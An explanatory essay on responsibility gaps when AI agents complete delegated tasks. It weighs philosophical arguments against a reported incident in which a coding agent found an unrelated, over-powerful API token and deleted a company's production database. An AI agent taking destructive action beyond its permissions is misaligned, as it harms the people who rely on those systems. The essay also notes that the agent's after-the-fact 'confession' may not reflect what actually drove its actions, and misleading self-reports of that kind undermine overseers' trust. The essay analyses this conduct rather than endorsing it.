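# Responsibility gaps when AI agents complete tasks on their own: who answers for failures and who learns from successes

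## AI agents, delegation and the senses of responsibility

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for an outcome, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the term to learning machines in 2004, and the problem has become practical now that businesses hand whole tasks to AI agents. People disagree about who deserves blame, who owes an explanation and who should pay when such a task goes wrong. It may also be unclear whether any person earned the credit for a success or learned anything from the work.

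On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on the social network X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that did not match. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

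Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that stores PocketOS's data. The token also worked for everything else on the account, including deleting storage volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database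 gets their data* (2026). The remaining harm to argue about is therefore the disruption.

Railway's account, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the sequence of events but differs on two details. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers, but Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, while conceding that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane also believed that the backups were deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate off-site copies and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Both men agree that a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Someone deleting the same volume by hand on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

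### What an agent is, and who stands around it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so an agent also needs a program wrapped around the model. The program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, for instance to search the files or run a command. The program carries out the request and feeds the result back, and this loop continues until the model returns a message that the task is complete. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) contrast such systems with earlier AI tools that carried out strictly defined tasks, and stress that agents work over long periods with very little human intervention. At PocketOS, the error message was a result fed back through this loop, and it led the agent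 to search for a token and then to make the deletion.

End-to-end delegation means handing an agent a whole task, so that no person decides or approves the steps between instruction and result. It differs from asking a chatbot for a command and running it oneself, where a person still decides whether to act, and from delegation in which the agent must stop for approval before each risky step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as the division of a task into parts. The transfer of authority is easy to see, since the agent could run commands. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether responsibility can pass to software at all.

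In this case, the agent's instructions did not match its access. Crane reports that the agent was working under written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. The rule it later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. That rule does not mention storage volumes, though its purpose plainly covers them. The token, however, allowed the deletion. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a commentary on the case, observes that instructions and access are separate layers of authority, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for tasks that cannot be undone than for tasks such as drafting an email, and they give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task.

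Several parties were involved. Anthropic, the developer, built the model. Cursor built the tool that turned the model into an agent and wrote some of its rules. PocketOS, the deployer, used the agent on its own systems, and the user was whoever at PocketOS set the task that afternoon. Railway received and executed the command but had not chosen the agent or given it a task. Brinsa notes that "developer" is too broad a term here, because a model maker and an application company can each control a different part of what happens.

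The user gave the task directly to one agent. In other settings, the agent passes parts of the task to further agents, forming a delegation chain, a series of people or systems that each act on a task handed over by the one before. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain a small misreading of the original intention can spread, because each agent carries out any request that breaks no fixed rule.

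### One loss and several questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He held the storms responsible for the loss of his ship. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and the courts found him legally responsible for the deaths. *Hart on Responsibility* lists these four senses as role, cause, capacity and liability. The PocketOS case needs similar distinctions, because people arguing about who was "responsible" may be answering different questions.

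The agent's command caused the loss, but so did the powerful token in a file that the agent could read and Railway's choice to let programs delete volumes with immediate effect. Being a cause does not imply fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a careful scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is not morally responsible for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

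One sense of responsibility is the duty to prevent a failure before it happens, and more than one party had that duty. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands. He faults Railway for accepting a deletion without confirmation. He also advises other Railway customers to check what their tokens can do and whether they keep a second copy of their data elsewhere. PocketOS could have taken these precautions too.

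People are answerable when others can properly ask them to explain and justify their part in what happened. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) traces back at least to Aristotle the idea that answerability requires the ability to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. Asking for an explanation does not presume guilt, since the person may have a good one. Railway gave an explanation in Abdelwahab's article. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered.

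Crane also put the question to the agent, which replied with a page of apparent contrition. It listed the principles it had violated and admitted that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect nothing outside the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is better evidence of the rules the agent was working under than of why it broke them, because a model writes such an account afterwards from the record available to it, and the account may not match the process that led to the command.

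**Who is accountable, and to whom?** Accountability is narrower than answerability because it requires a particular body that can demand the explanation and act on it. The standard definition comes from the study of European government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not follow, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bovens therefore argues that openness is not enough. Railway's article was open and fairly candid, but it addressed the public, and its readers had no power to question the company further.

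By this definition, PocketOS was accountable to the rental firms, at least informally, because they could demand an explanation and take their business elsewhere. Railway was accountable to PocketOS in the same way. A court could become a forum for any of the companies. Bovens uses the term "problem of many eyes" for cases where one actor faces several forums that each judge by different criteria. The problem of many hands is the reverse, where a forum faces so many contributors that it cannot tell whom to call to account.

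Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A person can be liable without being to blame, because strict liability requires payment even from someone who took every reasonable care. Plenty of blameworthy conduct also creates no liability. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Whether anyone owes PocketOS money, or PocketOS owes its customers money, depends on contracts and the general law of negligence.

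**Who is blameworthy?** To be blameworthy is to deserve resentment, censure or punishment for a fault, and most of the argument over responsibility gaps concerns this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* cites P. F. Strawson's observation that we resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident, because we care about the attitude behind it. The size of the damage therefore does not settle who is blameworthy. Nobody at any of the four companies wanted the database gone, so they could be blamed only for carelessness. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls blaming the agent itself absurd at present, arguing that blame and punishment have no point when their target cannot feel them.

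### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually judge blameworthiness by two conditions. The control condition requires that a person had suitable control over the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks.

If it rains at an outdoor wedding, no one blames the organiser for the weather, but the guests may well blame her for not hiring a tent, because that was within her control. "Suitable" control is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt devised a case to show that it doesn't require the ability to act differently. Jones is considering some action, and Black will force him to do it if he hesitates. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible for the action even though he could not have avoided it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza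 concluded from such cases that responsibility requires only "guidance control", which means that the action must come from the person's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding must respond to reasons.

These theories deal with people's control over their own actions. With an agent, the harmful step comes after the last thing any person did, so it matters *when* someone must have had control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she did control her decision to drive. One of the main disputes is whether handing a task to an agent is like that decision, and Matthias's argument depends on it being different.

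The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a scene in a gym. John presses a button on the wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He loses that excuse if he ignored a sign above the button that warned what it did, because then his ignorance is his own fault. The entry distinguishes four things John might need to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and what he could do instead.

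Philosophers disagree about the third of these, awareness of consequences. Some hold that a person must have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others think foreseeing a more general kind is enough. In the PocketOS case, probably no one foresaw that an agent would use a token meant for web domains to delete a production volume. But the general risk that an agent able to run commands might run a destructive one was known, since there were written rules against some commands of that sort. Everyone involved may therefore have an excuse under the stricter view, even if perhaps no one does under the looser one.

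Crane appeals to this condition in his own defence, writing that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Railway's admission that its process steered customers towards overly powerful tokens supports him. But by his own account, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, which weakens his defence. The condition also applies to Railway. According to Crane, the company was promoting a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion, so it had reason to think about what agents might do there.

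### If the repair had worked

Suppose the agent had fixed the credential mismatch and reported the task complete. A person would still have given an instruction, and the result would still have come from a string of steps that nobody chose. Praise, like blame, depends on control and knowledge, although philosophers have paid far more attention to blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral responsibility. Whoever typed the instruction might not deserve credit for the repair. Nobody at PocketOS might have known afterwards what had been wrong, or been able to fix the next mismatch by hand.

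Crane learned from the failure what his token could do, and Railway changed its system so that deletions sent by programs now also wait 48 hours. Bovens treats learning as one of the standards for judging an accountability arrangement, and the public row seems to have produced some here. If the repair had succeeded, nobody would have had a reason to check the token or the deletion rules. Delegating whole tasks to agents therefore raises the questions of who answers for the failures and who learns from the successes.

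## The argument that no one is responsible

Suppose everyone involved in the PocketOS case had been careful and the agent had deleted the database anyway. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would increasingly cause harm in this way, with no one to blame for it. His argument has five premises, some of which he states more openly than others:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it.
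2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, so one or the other is responsible for what the machine does.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a machine that learns in use will do, so neither has enough control over it.
4. The machine is not a fit bearer of responsibility.
5. Someone should nevertheless answer for the harm that such machines cause.

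If all five are true, such harms leave a responsibility gap.

Matthias uses "control" broadly. A person has it only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among alternatives. This combines the control and knowledge conditions, so someone who cannot predict a machine counts as lacking control over it. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although strict liability can make a person legally responsible without being morally responsible.

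The manual matters because it lists what the machine will do in normal operation. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for those effects. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual for a simple object may be unwritten. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

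Machine learning upsets this arrangement. The author of a conventional program writes every statement and can trace any error. A neural network's information is spread across numerical weights, so its designer can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the results, can continue while the machine is in use. The designer must then allow errors, because the machine improves by learning from them.

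### Four machines

Matthias begins with a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the decision depended on data the vehicle gathered on Mars. The example supports the claim about prediction fairly well for the operator but less well for the programmer. The programmer assumed that similar ground would look similar and could have asked what would happen if it didn't. The example gives almost no support to the claim that someone should answer, since the only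 loss is a vehicle that its owners chose to risk.

In the second example, a lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a given morning. It could still have controlled the lift without predicting its behaviour, because a fixed limit on waiting times would have prevented the harm. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

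The cancer-diagnosis system examines biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this leads to more false alarms, and it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. This is the least convincing example of a failure of prediction. It looks more like a justified risk, because the designers foresaw this kind of error and preferred it to missing cancers. But it does show why human supervision may be unavailable, since a clinic with an expert to check each result would not need the machine.

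The last example is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. The demand that someone should answer is strongest in this case. Matthias leaves open whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible. Anyone could have predicted that a robot free to change how it moves might knock over a child, even if no one could have predicted the gallop. The example therefore supports the argument that no one is responsible only if responsibility requires foresight of the specific behaviour.

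### Accidents and necessary errors

Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for the vehicle lost in the sandstorm, so the absence of a responsible person cannot be the whole problem. Society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. He thinks the new problem is that some machines now cannot work without making errors, whereas errors used to be flaws that a better engineer could remove. He also expects such machines to become more common, because tasks such as traffic control are too complex for fixed programs. People would therefore be choosing, as a matter of policy, to accept continuing harms that no one controls.

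Matthias says less about why someone should answer for these harms when no one has to answer for the sandstorm. He warns that the gap threatens the consistency of society's moral framework and the basis of liability law. A defender could add that the child and the patient, unlike a space agency, never agreed to the risk, but that is a better reason to compensate them than to blame someone. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

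### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for the two premises that Matthias leaves largely undefended. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons in surrender. There is no targeting error. The system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the killing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

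The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. Sparrow excuses them mainly because an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for the actions of children who have left home.

The commanding officer is harder to excuse. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow applies the same reasoning to weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks this reasoning fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order influences the attack but does not determine it.

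The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible makes them a candidate for punishment, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but neither would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, or to remorse if they found they had punished an innocent robot. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still risk a person's life, and the reason for building it was to avoid that risk.

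Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control him but doesn't understand enough to be responsible for killing. He argues that having no one responsible is intolerable in war, because respect for the enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong because it would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame.

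Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, finds a tension in Sparrow's treatment of the officer, who accepts the risk by deploying the weapon but is not accountable for the resulting harm. Replies based on foreseeable risk start from this tension. Porter also doubts that responsibility depends on suffering, since the question of who is responsible comes before the question of punishment. She thinks that robots as sophisticated as the ones Sparrow describes would seemingly be as responsible as humans in the same role. His argument needs a machine that makes choices independent enough to excuse the officer but is not a moral agent, and it is doubtful that one machine can meet both conditions.

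The argument is also hard to apply to office work. Sparrow insists on a responsible person because of a principle about killing in war, and the respect that principle requires is not owed to property such as a car rental database.

### Prediction when the weights stay fixed

Matthias wrote about machines that learn in use, but a language model's weights usually stay the same from its release until the developer trains a new version. The model that deleted PocketOS's database had not changed through use since Anthropic tested it. If the third premise requires weights to change during use, it doesn't apply to most of today's agents.

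But his own examples do not require that. The Mars vehicle learns by adding entries to a database, and an agent with a memory does much the same when it saves notes from one task and the surrounding program feeds them back to the model during the next. Even an agent without a memory receives new text at every step. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, says this text comes from the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, tool results, other agents and the wider environment. It concludes that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control. At PocketOS, the decisive inputs were a credential mismatch and a stray token, and Anthropic could not have tested for that combination in advance. Still, "complete" control is too high a standard, since a driver on an icy road doesn't have it either.

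Porter uses a more exact standard, Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, and asks whether a system's behaviour responds to reasons that the people using it would recognise. She imagines a care-home robot that lifts residents out of their chairs and adapts its force to their preferences. One resident expresses himself in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. No human carer would have treated the noise of a lawnmower as a reason to use more force. Porter concludes that people lose control in some cases but not all.

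Chance adds to the difficulty, because the same instruction can lead to different actions. A language model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models through the same tasks repeatedly and scored how consistent the outcomes were. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

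Suppose one agent always completes the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of completing each. Their average success rates are identical, but the first has a consistency score of 1 and the second 0.64. A deployer could keep the first agent away from the task it fails, but the second could fail any of them. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents coped with rephrased instructions and whether their stated confidence matched their results. They found that two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability.

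Developers can know how often an agent fails without knowing when it will fail next. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) similarly argues that people can describe the general tendencies of a chatbot that gives personal advice, but that no one controls a specific answer, and that each party can point to the system's complexity to reduce its own share of responsibility. Matthias wrote earlier that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

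His dismissal is too quick. Anyone who knows an agent's failure rate and the kind of damage it can do knows what risk they are taking, even if they can't identify the next failure. They can also limit the damage without predicting the agent's behaviour. A token that worked only for web domains would have protected PocketOS's database whatever the agent tried. The third premise is true of single failures, but it is wrong if it means that developers and deployers know too little to take precautions.

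Supervising an agent during its task is a separate difficulty, and Matthias's argument about it still holds. He noted that people cannot oversee a machine that acts too fast for them or out of their sight. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent may keep operating after its owner dies.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

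Matthias set aside whether machines are intelligent, because he thought the gap concerned only the humans involved. But he described a responsible person as someone who can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or as a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Language-model agents now produce explanations on request, so the fourth premise needs more defence than he gave it.

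List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to argue that such agents are at least candidates. He holds that a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. We should judge whether it meets these conditions by whether they are part of the best explanation of its behavior. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation works just as well. For the PocketOS agent, the natural explanation is that it was trying to fix a credential mismatch and wrongly believed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A description of the model's internal calculations would explain much less. List denies that the underlying mechanism rules out choice, since human choices also depend on cells that don't make choices.

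The philosopher Frank Martela applied these conditions to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to an imaginary killer drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that both met all three. But Martela calls free will "not a sufficient condition" for moral responsibility, and List agrees. Animals may have free will in List's sense, but a morally responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought.

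*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that a responsible agent must be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, and that current models cannot. The PocketOS agent changed its method when it met an obstacle, but its goal came from the user. However, models do refuse some tasks on ethical grounds. They got those standards from training, but people also get standards from their upbringing, so the origin of a standard cannot by itself determine whether an agent can be responsible.

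Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not responsible agents. On this view, responsibility requires commitments, and a commitment must mean something to the one who makes it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. Keshet also argues that picking text at random according to probabilities is not choosing, and that writing out intermediate steps before an answer doesn't change this, because the model produces those steps by the same process. A model may generate several solutions and keep the most frequent one without endorsing any of them.

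Parts of this argument fit today's agents poorly. Keshet describes models that learn to predict human text and never train on their own output, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains models on what they generate. Agents also receive results from the systems they act on, so their symbols have some connection to the world. List would reply that describing the mechanism does not settle whether a description in terms of reasons is also true. The requirement that an agent be able to treat an action as its own is harder to meet.

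The agent's written apology to Crane seems to meet it, but according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the apology included the sentence "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." Taken literally, that is as much an excuse as an admission, because it denies the knowledge that blame requires. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots, so the contrition may only reflect a habit of pleasing the user. When people accept blame, others expect it to affect what they do next. Writing the apology did not change the model's weights, and unless someone saved the exchange and fed it back, the agent would begin its next task without any record of it. An agent that kept such a record and reliably acted on it would be closer to answering for its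 conduct.

A machine might still be an unfit target for blame because it could not feel the blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* raises this objection but adds that feeling alone would not be enough. A dog can feel pain, but no one holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter does not rule out that machines will one day feel something. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same job, which raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to suppose that a robot could feel pain. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead argues that people confer moral standing within their own practices and that a system's inner capacities are secondary. Legal personhood is a separate matter, since a company can be a legal person without feeling anything.

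The fourth premise looks safe for now, since even List and Martela stop short of calling these systems morally responsible. If it ever became false, the people involved would not automatically be excused. People often share responsibility, as when one person orders a crime and another commits it, but Sparrow assumes that no one else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Martela, quoted in ZME Science, also argues that responsibility can be shared, using the example of a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, and he thinks that blaming an AI system would likewise leave its developer responsible.

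## Replies that someone is responsible after all

The PocketOS case can't show whether responsibility gaps exist, because several people could have been more careful. A better test is a case in which everyone took reasonable care. In an invented example, a housing association uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. The developer tested the underlying model thoroughly and published its failure rates. The association gave the agent access only to the repair calendar and ran it alongside staff for six months, during which it made fewer mistakes than they did. On a Friday in January, a housing officer asks the agent to clear duplicate bookings before the weekend, a task it has done well every week. That morning, a heating contractor changed how its software writes flat numbers, so boiler repairs for two neighbours look like one job entered twice. The agent merges them, and the contractor mends only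 one boiler. The other tenant, who is 81, spends the weekend without heating and goes to hospital with hypothermia.

Assume that any further check would have cost more than anyone could reasonably demand. Matthias would conclude that no one is responsible.

### Taking a known risk

Matthias excused developers and users because they cannot control what a learning machine will do. Some critics reply that people still control whether to take the risk. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) attributes this view to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a commander may not control a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes but does control the risk of it. Porter likewise traces responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who decided to delegate.

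*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* develops the reply by arguing that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, could weigh their options and decide, and had the relevant knowledge. Matthias and Sparrow also require that people control events after setting them in motion. The chapter rejects this requirement because the driver with epilepsy is responsible for injuring the cyclist even though she had lost control of the car. It also uses Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against the requirement. An officer who gives a child a gun cannot control what the child does next, yet most people would hold the officer responsible if the child killed civilians.

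The chapter then applies this reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car. The owner doesn't know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited, and the owner knows, or ought to know, that the car might hit a cyclist. According to the chapter, opponents must show either that the ordinary practice of holding risk-takers responsible is mistaken or that autonomous systems differ from other risks in some way that matters.

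This is a good answer to several of Matthias's examples, including the robot dog that galloped into a child. It is less convincing for people who have little say in the decision. The car's owner chose to buy it, but the housing officer uses whatever software the association provides. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, similarly notes that military commanders may be responsible for a weapon, but that other uses of AI have no one in a matching role.

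The usual reply is that some harms occur despite all reasonable care. The chapter partly accepts this, allowing that there may be a gap when no one could have foreseen the consequences. *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (Himmelreich and Köhler, 2022) describes such a case, in which a carefully developed and diligently tested system causes harm, and no one could have foreseen either the harm or the kind of failure that led to it. Such cases will be rare if responsibility requires only that someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Anyone at the housing association could have foreseen that the agent would occasionally miss a repair and that a missed repair in January might put someone in hospital, even though no one there could have foreseen the mix-up over flat numbers.

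A more serious difficulty is that someone can foresee a risk without being wrong to take it. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy partly because her decision sounds reckless. Suppose instead that she takes her medication, has gone ten years without a seizure and has her doctor's permission to drive. She still knows that a seizure is possible, but few people would blame her if she had one. Similarly, the housing association knew that the agent would make mistakes, but also that its staff made more. If knowing about a risk were enough for blame, the association would have been more blameworthy before it adopted the agent.

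Sparrow wanted someone whom it could be fair to punish, and it would be unfair to punish an association that made the right decision. It would not help to say that a responsible person is only a *candidate* for punishment and need not be punished. So under the chapter's reply, careless developers and deployers can no longer use unpredictability as an excuse, but careful ones are still blameless.

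Some critics accept that result. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) hold that some harms from such machines are blameless and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. The tenant's illness would then be an accident. This position is consistent, but it denies that a responsible person is needed rather than identifying one.

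*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that an AI system can bear no responsibility, so people bear all of it. Designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting in which they place it, and operators for checking what it does. But people don't necessarily bear all the responsibility just because a machine bears none. A sandstorm can't be responsible for anything either, and that doesn't make the technician steering Matthias's Mars vehicle any more responsible. In the housing case, the designers and the association met the paper's requirements. The officer didn't check each merged booking, but requiring this would amount to banning end-to-end delegation.

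### Answering without fault

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, stops looking for fault. He understands responsibility as answerability, and answering, for him, means giving the reasons that justified one's conduct. An eyewitness can report what happened and a neurologist can explain what caused it, but neither is answering in this sense. Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two clauses are true of them:

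1. **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Anyone who meets both clauses is answerable, even without carelessness or bad intentions. Kiener therefore calls this "strict" moral answerability, taking the word from law. Unlike strict liability, it lets people escape blame by showing that they took care.

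His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener stipulates that the driver was not negligent and neither intended nor could have foreseen what happened. The driver still caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he meets both clauses. The child's parents are entitled to ask him about it, and he is obliged to reply. He might say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this reply even if they already know that he drove carefully, because they may need to hear it from him.

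Most philosophers who write about answerability disagree. David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting a child, and when he looks back at his decisions he finds nothing to change. Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable.

Kiener's argument against this view begins with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose a father has good reason to take his children to the beach and doesn't do it. Even if he had an excellent excuse, his original reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which may be to go tomorrow, to make it up to them in another way, or at least to apologise. Kiener applies this to the lorry driver. The driver must not shrug and call the death bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would be disrespectful and would add a further injury,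 which Kiener calls "expressive harm". By answering the parents, the driver avoids this harm and recognises that the accident has created a relationship between him and them. He also gives some power to the people who suffered most, since they may now demand something of him.

The step from the father to the driver is open to question, because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took every precaution, so it is unclear which of his reasons remains unmet. Kiener replies that the purpose of the precautions was to keep people from harm, and that this purpose failed. But a failed purpose is not obviously an unmet obligation. A critic could also say that the driver must respond with sympathy and honesty even if he was not responsible for the death, since a passer-by who was indifferent to it would be callous too. Kiener's best answer is that the driver owes the parents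 more than a passer-by does, and that his two clauses explain the difference. He offers the argument as an inference to the best explanation and says that it is not a conclusive proof.

### From one driver to too many people

If the lorry drives itself and hits a pedestrian, no single person takes the driver's place. Engineers wrote the software, testers simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, designers built the display that warns the user, consultants estimated the risks, and a user sent the lorry out. Kiener has to show that people who played such small, indirect parts can still meet the causation clause.

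Kiener's invented cases involve Carol, an engineer, and Dan, who owns or operates the vehicle. In one case, an anomaly in Carol's software and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings each make the vehicle accelerate, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Kiener holds both fully answerable, following Michael Zimmerman's argument that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too. In another case, Dan's settings cause the crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise. Kiener holds only Dan answerable here, because the backup system never did anything.

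More often, each contribution is necessary but insufficient. Suppose Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the vehicle up, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. The vehicle skids and crashes only because of both together. Philosophers disagree about whether Carol and Dan are less responsible here than when either contribution would have been enough. Each does less if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference, since removing either contribution would have prevented the crash. Kiener doesn't need to settle this, because he treats answerability as all or nothing. The size of a contribution can affect how strongly someone is obliged to answer and whom the victims should approach first, but even a tiny contribution makes a person answerable.

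For the obligation clause, Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system must guard against the risks that normally come with doing so. They also have duties specific to their roles, such as testing for rare conditions or staying alert at the wheel. Many people will therefore meet both clauses whenever an AI system causes harm. On this view there is no responsibility gap, and the problem is that too many people are responsible.

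In the housing case, the association and the officer are answerable, because both contributed to the missed repair and had a duty to see that tenants had heating. The heating contractor probably is too. The neighbour whose boiler broke in the same week also contributed, but had no duty to guard against booking errors.

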